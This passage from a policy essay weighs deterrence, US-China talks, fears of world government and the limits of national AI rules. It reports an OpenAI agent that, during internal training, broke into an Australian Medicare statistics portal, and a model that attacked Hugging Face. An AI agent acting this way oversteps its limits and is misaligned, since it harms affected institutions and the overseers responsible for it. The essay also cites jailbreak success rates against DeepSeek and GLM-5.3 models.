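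This approach has a big advantage over a treaty, because China would not have to sign or promise anything. It also gives states a reason not to pursue an overwhelming lead, since a state that came close to one would risk being attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own chips, and they support tracking chips so that terrorists cannot obtain powerful AI.

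Critics doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that a state might miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms instead of a bigger data centre. It might also mistake ordinary research for a rush to build superintelligence and attack without cause. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state must strike before the harm occurs, based on uncertain intelligence.

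Sabotage may also fail. Suppose a rival spreads its work over ten data centres and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all ten is only 35 per cent. Even a successful attack would usually delay a project rather than end it, and the rival might hide its next project underground. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also lead to the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

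Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can fairly reply that states have lived with vague red lines and imperfect intelligence before, and that the threat of sabotage can discourage a state from racing for AI dominance even if sabotage isn't certain. But the best ways to make MAIM safer are for rivals to agree on what would provoke an attack and to let each other see that they aren't doing it. Those measures would make up much of a treaty. Deterrence might therefore help enforce a treaty, but relying on it instead of a treaty is risky.

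### What China says it wants

The case for relying on a lead or on threats is much weaker if China would accept limits. China has called for international rules on AI for several years. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says AI should always remain under human control. It supports risk-based testing and discussion of an international institution within the UN. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of "technological monopolies" to disrupt supply chains, which is plainly a complaint about American export controls. A month later China joined the United States and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which said frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

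China's later proposals focused on access to AI and on China's own role in governing it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries use AI. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

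These proposals show that China is open to some international governance, but none would require it to slow down its frontier developers. China did not sign the September 2026 call for control of frontier models or the Paris declaration in November. In February 2026 it and the United States both declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Chinese companies' safety record is also poor by American standards. Anthropic's paper notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, that test measured protection against misuse, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI.

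China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it was rejecting an essay in which he also asked Washington to deny China chips. The US government has never publicly proposed a limit on frontier AI development that would apply equally to both countries. Until it does, the evidence doesn't support confident claims that China would refuse one.

### The record of talks

The Biden administration held one formal meeting with China on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides did not issue a joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions. Amodei, who was not at the meeting, told ChinaTalk that he understood the Chinese side had shown little interest in safety.

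In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, so it is the firmest point of agreement on record. But it is not legally binding, and neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let AI launch its missiles.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again at the White House in September (CSIS, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026). The May meeting gives reason to treat one-sided announcements with care, because a White House fact sheet said the leaders had agreed on points about Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). Expectations for the September AI talks were modest. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might try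 to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), although Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) covers the leaders' conversation over tea that day without mentioning AI. The omission is only weak evidence of a disagreement, since the article describes a single conversation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence"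 for AI. Axios described a planned "super intelligence" dialogue as well as the channel.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all military uses. But only the American side reported this agreement, and Voice of America (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

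The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two powers, and he was equally doubtful that anyone was regulating the race between companies. The incident channel has been progress since then, but neither government has accepted a limit on any AI system.

### What would count as evidence

Anthropic's paper claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The nuclear precedents mostly suggest the opposite. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under international control but proposed to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. It accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. China has likewise refused to join nuclear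 arms talks with the United States and Russia while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

China would probably resist any limit that froze the American lead. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a US-China deal to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. If the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, a freeze would keep the ratio at 10 to 1. If each could add 5 units, the ratio would fall to 15 to 6, or 2.5 to 1. China would much prefer the second deal, and supporters of an American lead would strongly oppose it. Whether the two countries agree may depend as much on the details of the limit as on how much either side fears AI.

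China might agree to limits and then break them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical that countries had agreed to stop making by 2010, were rising again. Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. This case is encouraging because outsiders caught the cheating and the Chinese government helped to end it. But the government had little to gain from protecting a few factories that used CFC-11 to make foam, whereas it might order a secret AI project itself.

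China's statements about human control are poor evidence of whether it would keep an agreement, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China would keep an agreement. If a sincere China would endorse human control with 90 per cent probability and an insincere one with 80 per cent, an endorsement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 33 per cent. Actions that a cheating government would be reluctant to take can be much stronger evidence. If a sincere China had a 50 per cent chance of letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres and an insincere one only 5 per cent, letting them in should raise the estimate from 30 per cent to 81 per cent.

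China's use of the incident channel will provide an early test. Reporting an embarrassing failure at a Chinese company would count in China's favour, while closing the channel during a dispute over Taiwan would count against it. The precedents are discouraging. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and China suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

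Other conduct would be better evidence of whether China would agree to limits. China could show willingness by publishing tests of its best models for loss of control, holding back a profitable model because it failed them, or disclosing where its largest data centres are. Demanding chips in return for promises that nobody could check would suggest the opposite, as would exempting military projects from any limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Each side could then find out whether the other was willing to work on enforcing a limit before accepting one itself.

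Evidence that AI is dangerous could also change China's position. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that only a convincing demonstration of danger to every country might persuade China and the United States to hold back, and that producing one should be the top priority of anyone who wanted a pause. The attack on Hugging Face has since helped persuade Amodei to support a slower pace. For an agreement, similar evidence would have to persuade leaders in both Beijing and Washington.

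## The case that global control is the greater danger

Some people would be more alarmed than relieved if China and the United States agreed to hold back on AI. A regime able to stop dangerous AI in every country would need power over governments and companies, and perhaps over private individuals. If a tyrant took control of it, there might be no free country left to resist, and the result could be as bad as the disaster the regime was meant to prevent.

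### An urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for such a regime and also gives some good reasons to fear it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck. Nuclear bombs happen to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

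Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this present condition, states cannot reliably prevent every dangerous act by their citizens, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which includes disasters well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

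Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| What goes wrong | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make at home | Policing that stops attacks in advance, in every country |
| A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Effective global governance |
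| Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone able to run the experiment is cautious |

To stop people from making bombs at home, a state would have to watch everyone closely enough to step in before an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers at "patriot monitoring stations" decide whether to send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A single country that opted out could doom the rest, so an effective global authority would have to overrule even a state that refused because its constitution protected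 privacy.

Bostrom warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Even building a surveillance system and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system, but he does not conclude that the world should build it. In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the argument, saying that relying too heavily on governance has its own dangers.

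The Panopticon has little to do with the current AI race. Bostrom counts a race to superintelligence among the cases where a few powerful actors have reason to do something devastating, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. He doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much in such cases, and thinks it could make conflict between states worse. His argument therefore supports a strong agreement between governments on AI, but supports mass surveillance only if individuals become able to build dangerous systems themselves.

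### Tyranny without an exit

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that a world government would remove the main thing that has brought down totalitarian regimes. The chapter appeared in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited.

Caplan notes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In a draft he quoted on the blog Econlib (2005), he asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks a totalitarian regime survives only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. Those leaders then see how much better life is elsewhere and lose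 faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no free rivals to disillusion its future leaders or defeat it in war.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government by moving somewhere better. He supports globalisation and thinks countries can solve shared problems without a common government.

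Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He found it "particularly scary" that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government. But he wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Caplan's estimate gives a rough idea of how dangerous a treaty would have to be to do more harm than good. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The treaty would then be a mistake only if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 5 percentage points, which is as much as his whole estimate for the next thousand years. That seems a lot for a body that inspects data centres, but much less for a world government, which is the case he had in mind. People who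 consider endless oppression worse than extinction should accept only a smaller increase.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, expresses this fear in religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before the end of history. Thiel says the word can also mean a type of person or a political system. In an interview recorded by the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he discussed two early twentieth-century stories in which the Antichrist takes over the world, though neither explains convincingly how. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons have since made such a takeover plausible, because a would-be ruler can now win power by constantly talking about Armageddon and offering people "peace and safety".

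Thiel argues that frightened people would accept a world state they would otherwise refuse. Nobody could leave it, so he compares it to "East Germany with no escape", and he expects its absolute power to corrupt it absolutely. To stop anyone from programming dangerous AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Thiel also takes the danger of Armageddon seriously, but he thinks people leave a world state off their lists of existential risks because they see it as the solution to the others. He thinks they should worry about it more because hardly anyone does.

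Thiel also considers stagnation dangerous. New technologies carry risks, he says, but it is "even more dangerous not to do them". In an economy that has stopped growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects politics there to become nastier and more totalitarian. He wants a narrow path between catastrophe and world government. He does not reject every treaty, but he wants people who deeply distrust free trade to negotiate trade agreements.

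Thiel was blunter in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who "argue for world government to stop science". This is unfair to Bostrom, who thinks a general halt to science is unrealistic and could itself be an existential catastrophe. Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo points out. He also described the United States as the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, a mysterious force in one of Paul's letters that holds the Antichrist back.

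Two essays that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things develop the idea. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) traces it through fiction, including the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion to frighten the superpowers into forming a world government. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw signs of the Antichrist in a liberal theologian's plan for world peace through a shared ethic. The second essay mentions AI only once, among the dangers that young people fear, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents it as an attack on technology regulators. The lectures and the Hoover interview are therefore better guides to Thiel's view of AI rules.

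The best historical evidence for Thiel comes from the years after Hiroshima. *Voyages to the End of the World* describes a 1946 film, *One World or None?*, which presented international control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer agreed that only a world government could secure a lasting peace, and that the alternative was atomic war. In the eighty years since, there has been neither a world government nor a nuclear war, so Thiel can fairly say that frightened experts offered a false choice. But countries avoided nuclear war partly through treaties and inspections, none of which turned into a world government. They may also have been lucky. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

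Thiel's claim about stagnation is weaker. In 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. If so, limiting the most powerful models would hardly halt growth. AI so important that limiting it would cause stagnation is probably also powerful enough to be dangerous. Many proposed limits, including the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty, would also leave most AI unrestricted.

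### Theologians and sceptics

Several theologians think Thiel misreads his sources. One, writing for USC Dornsife, points out that Paul never explains what the restraining force is, so Thiel's interpretation reflects Silicon Valley more than it does Paul. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to some of these ideas decades ago, is wary of giving any state the role of restrainer. His *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the idea of a restraining power to archaic religion rather than Christianity. In an earlier article, he argued that sincere faith restrains evil well enough. Thiel's use of "peace and safety" is also unusual. Most readers take the verse as a warning to people who feel secure just before disaster, which would suit those who warn about AI at least as well as those who dismiss the warnings.

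Catholics disagree about Thiel's portrait of Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts his main thesis, while the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says he misunderstands Benedict. When Thiel lectured in Rome in March 2026, Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change". Pope Leo XIV has called for stronger regulation of AI, according to RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?*.

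Other critics accuse Thiel of serving his own interests. Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who might restrict his investments, though he does not think the theology is insincere. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) go further in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, calling the theology a marketing cover for private intelligence companies such as Palantir. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it, especially since Caplan and Somin reach similar conclusions without his investments. Palantir's sale of surveillance technology to governments is a more awkward problem. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find that technology useful.

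Lichtenberg also objects that Thiel's language shuts down debate. It is hard to bargain with someone you regard as a servant of the Antichrist, even over negotiable matters such as how many data centres an inspector may visit.

### From a treaty to a world government

Thiel moves quickly from limits on AI to a world state. The inspection bodies that already exist have far less power than a government:

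| Body | What it can examine | How it gets access | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear material and related sites | Agreements that each state accepts | Its board can report them to the UN Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Chemical weapons and parts of the chemical industry | Routine visits, and short-notice inspections at another member's request | Members can suspend their rights or refer them to the UN |
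| UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991–98 | Almost any site in the country | The Security Council imposed it after Iraq lost a war | Sanctions, and eventually American and British air strikes |
| A possible AI treaty body | Large data centres and the supply of advanced chips | A treaty between states | Penalties that member states carry out |
| A world government | Anything it chooses | Its own police | Its own courts, prisons and army |

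The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 without acquiring the power to tax or arrest anyone. Countries can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

A ban on superintelligence could not let any state opt out, because one successful violation might be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares would, if necessary, use force even against states that had never signed. There would therefore be no exit from the ban on this one activity. AI inspectors might also learn more than nuclear inspectors do, because hospitals, banks and armies all use the same kinds of chips that the inspectors would monitor.

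However, Caplan's argument applies only if the treaty body goes on to take over the rest of government. A country barred from building superintelligence could still set its own taxes and hold its own elections. It could also still take in refugees, so people would have somewhere to go, and there would still be free countries whose example could demoralise a dictatorship's future leaders.

Treaty bodies sometimes grow. In 1951 six European countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which developed into the European Union, with its own parliament, court and currency. This is a good reason to write narrow limits into an AI treaty from the start. But the members agreed to each major expansion, the EU still has no army, and Britain was able to leave.

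### Data centres and private computers

Whether an AI treaty would require surveillance of individuals depends on how much compute it takes to build a dangerous system. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second in a training run, so one chip would need nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips and enough power for a small town. Inspectors would not need to monitor individuals' computer use to look for such a site.

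Training that needs less compute could change this. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, about 120 of the same chips would be enough after five years, and a single chip after a little more than nine. Better chips would shorten that time. AI would then resemble the bomb that anyone can make at home, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would begin to apply.

Governments could delay this by controlling the few factories that make advanced chips, or by restricting research into more efficient methods, which would affect what scientists may study and publish. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares already call for making it illegal to publish such research, and they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips fit in a single server, so this rule would reach many universities and small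 companies. Thiel's fear exaggerates what a treaty on large data centres would do, but it is a reasonable response to a permanent ban of this kind.

A treaty meant only to buy time would be less worrying. It could expire after ten years unless its members renewed it, and in that time researchers might learn how to control powerful systems or defend against them. Supporters of a ban would object that the treaty could expire before the problem is solved.

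### Power without a treaty

Refusing a treaty would not keep power dispersed either. Hughes (2008) complained in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that people who study catastrophes worry about the risks of government and forget that anarchy has risks too. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup applies to a company or a president as much as to an international agency.

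Caplan's own reasoning also suggests that people who fear a world state have reason to fear an unrestrained AI race. He thought the great technological danger was anything that helped a totalitarian regime solve the problem of succession. An AI system that carried out a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely would solve it, because the system would not lose faith in the cause. If the country that built the system first also gained a decisive military advantage, it could become a world government without a treaty. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the global control his argument calls for.

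A race could also lead to more surveillance. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so once a dangerous open-weight model is available, limits on large data centres can no longer contain it. If people then used it to cause a disaster, many voters would probably accept monitoring they would reject today. Bostrom similarly suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one built in a crisis.

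How dangerous a treaty would be depends heavily on whether it binds its enforcers. Bostrom mentions that a global authority could keep its own nuclear weapons to deter cheating. The equivalent for AI would be an international project with the only superintelligence, and whoever controlled that project could rule everyone else. A ban with no exceptions would give nobody a superintelligence, so it would be much harder to turn into a tyranny than a monopoly would be, even if the same inspectors enforced both.

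## How far one country's rules reach

The fourth of the six claims is that one country's laws cannot contain the risk from AI. If they could, nobody would need to accept even a small danger of tyranny. Whether the claim is true depends largely on how far other countries are behind the leader and how much progress they could make without it.

### A few companies, mostly in one country

The most capable models come from very few places. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model that has ranked first since 2023 has been American. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October 2026, with Google close behind. If one of these companies stopped, the other two would continue from almost the same level of capability, but the US government could stop all three.

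Computing power is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

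China's share is uncertain because of smuggling, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figures on who owns chips. In a separate study, it estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That total would then be about 2 million, or 13 per cent of the 15 million worldwide reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

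Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the world total. An American halt that covered only the well-known developers would therefore leave many chips available to others, including foreign companies that rent them.

### How far behind the followers are

A model's lag is usually measured as the time since the leaders first reached its score on some test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this for the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model,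 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on open weights would therefore leave a better Chinese model available for download.

Others have used the same approach with different tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but its result is close to the others. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* look only at skill in cyberattacks.

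| Followers and ability | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
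| Open-weight models, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight model, cyberattacks | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. This is consistent with the table, even though the gap sounds much smaller, because a small difference in score can take months to close. Kimi's score in December was about 8 per cent below that of the leading model.

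It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking, but it has probably shortened somewhat since 2025 and is not about to vanish. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was 93 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against judging every model by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. In cyberattacks, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026, and its latest tests suggest little change since then.

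All these figures are for models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

### How a capability crosses a border

Followers stay close partly because they do not have to rediscover everything. Published research is the oldest way for them to learn what others have found. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read and use.

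When a model's weights are released openly, users can download it and remove its safeguards. Five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 as highly capable in cyberattacks.

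Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires only access to those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it helps much less with overtaking, because the follower then has no better model to copy.

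Theft could eliminate the lag immediately. No one is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights from a leading American company, but in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Staff can also take knowledge abroad legally. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in 2025. Such researchers know which experiments failed, and published papers often leave that out.

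A government can address each of these routes by requiring companies to guard their weights and check who their customers are, and by restricting what they publish. These measures would slow followers that depend on American work, but they would not stop a Chinese company from making its own discoveries and releasing them to everyone.

### Chips and the cost of being first

Hardware is much harder to copy than software. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the specialised memory they need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that such a narrow supply chain is easier to monitor. It also gives suppliers a powerful way to deny buyers the hardware.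 Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute, already less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

No single country controls this supply chain, however. The United States needed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. Even the strongest form of national control therefore depends on cooperation among a few governments.

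The cost of the largest training runs also hinders followers, but mainly by keeping them from taking the lead. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, although Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 per cent as much. Kimi scored 145 on the capabilities index and Grok 147, and the margins of error overlap.

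At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, the final training run would have cost about $700 million for Grok and $6 million for Kimi. These sums leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they show how much cheaper it can be to catch up with a leading model than to build one. This is a weakness in laws that rely on compute thresholds, because Kimi K2 Thinking is below the thresholds for the strictest duties in both the EU (10²⁵ FLOP) and California (10²⁶ FLOP) but scored close to a model well above them.

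### Two incidents in 2026

AI can also cause harm abroad without its capabilities spreading to other countries. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation.

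Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who knew what, and when, from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent activity | 54 |
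| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

The Australian government was responsible for 9 of the 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

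Australia had no good way to prevent any of this. Nobody was selling the agent to Australians, so threatening to ban it from the market would have achieved nothing, and Australian officials had no right to inspect tests inside an American company. They could only respond afterwards. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI admitted that it had handled its response badly (Smalley and Greig 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). This was a respectable result for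 a friendly country with a functioning parliament, but a poorer country, or one on bad terms with Washington, might have got much less.

The United States could have done far more, such as requiring developers to use safeguards during internal tests and to promptly warn any foreign government affected by an incident. Under California's existing law, developers report incidents only to state officials.

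The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that national law falls short, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States. It does show how hard it can be to identify an attacker. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI did not say the model was its own until 21 July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). If the model had belonged to a Chinese company, American investigators could not have compelled that company to hand over its records.

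### If the leader stopped for two years

Suppose the United States halts frontier development for 24 months and the followers trail by *L* months. The followers first catch up at their usual pace, because they can learn from existing American models. They then continue on their own at a fraction *r* of the leader's former pace. By the end of the halt they have moved the frontier forward by *r* × (24 − *L*) months' worth of progress, compared with 24 months' worth without a halt. The halt therefore delays progress by 24 − *r* × (24 − *L*) months.

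The table uses the current open-weight lag (3 months), the average Chinese lag since 2023 (7 months), and the largest Chinese lag in that period (14 months).

| Followers' independent progress | Delay if they trail by 3 months | By 7 months | By 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (*r* = 1) | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Slow (*r* = 0.5) | 13.5 months | 15.5 months | 19 months |
| Zero (*r* = 0) | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

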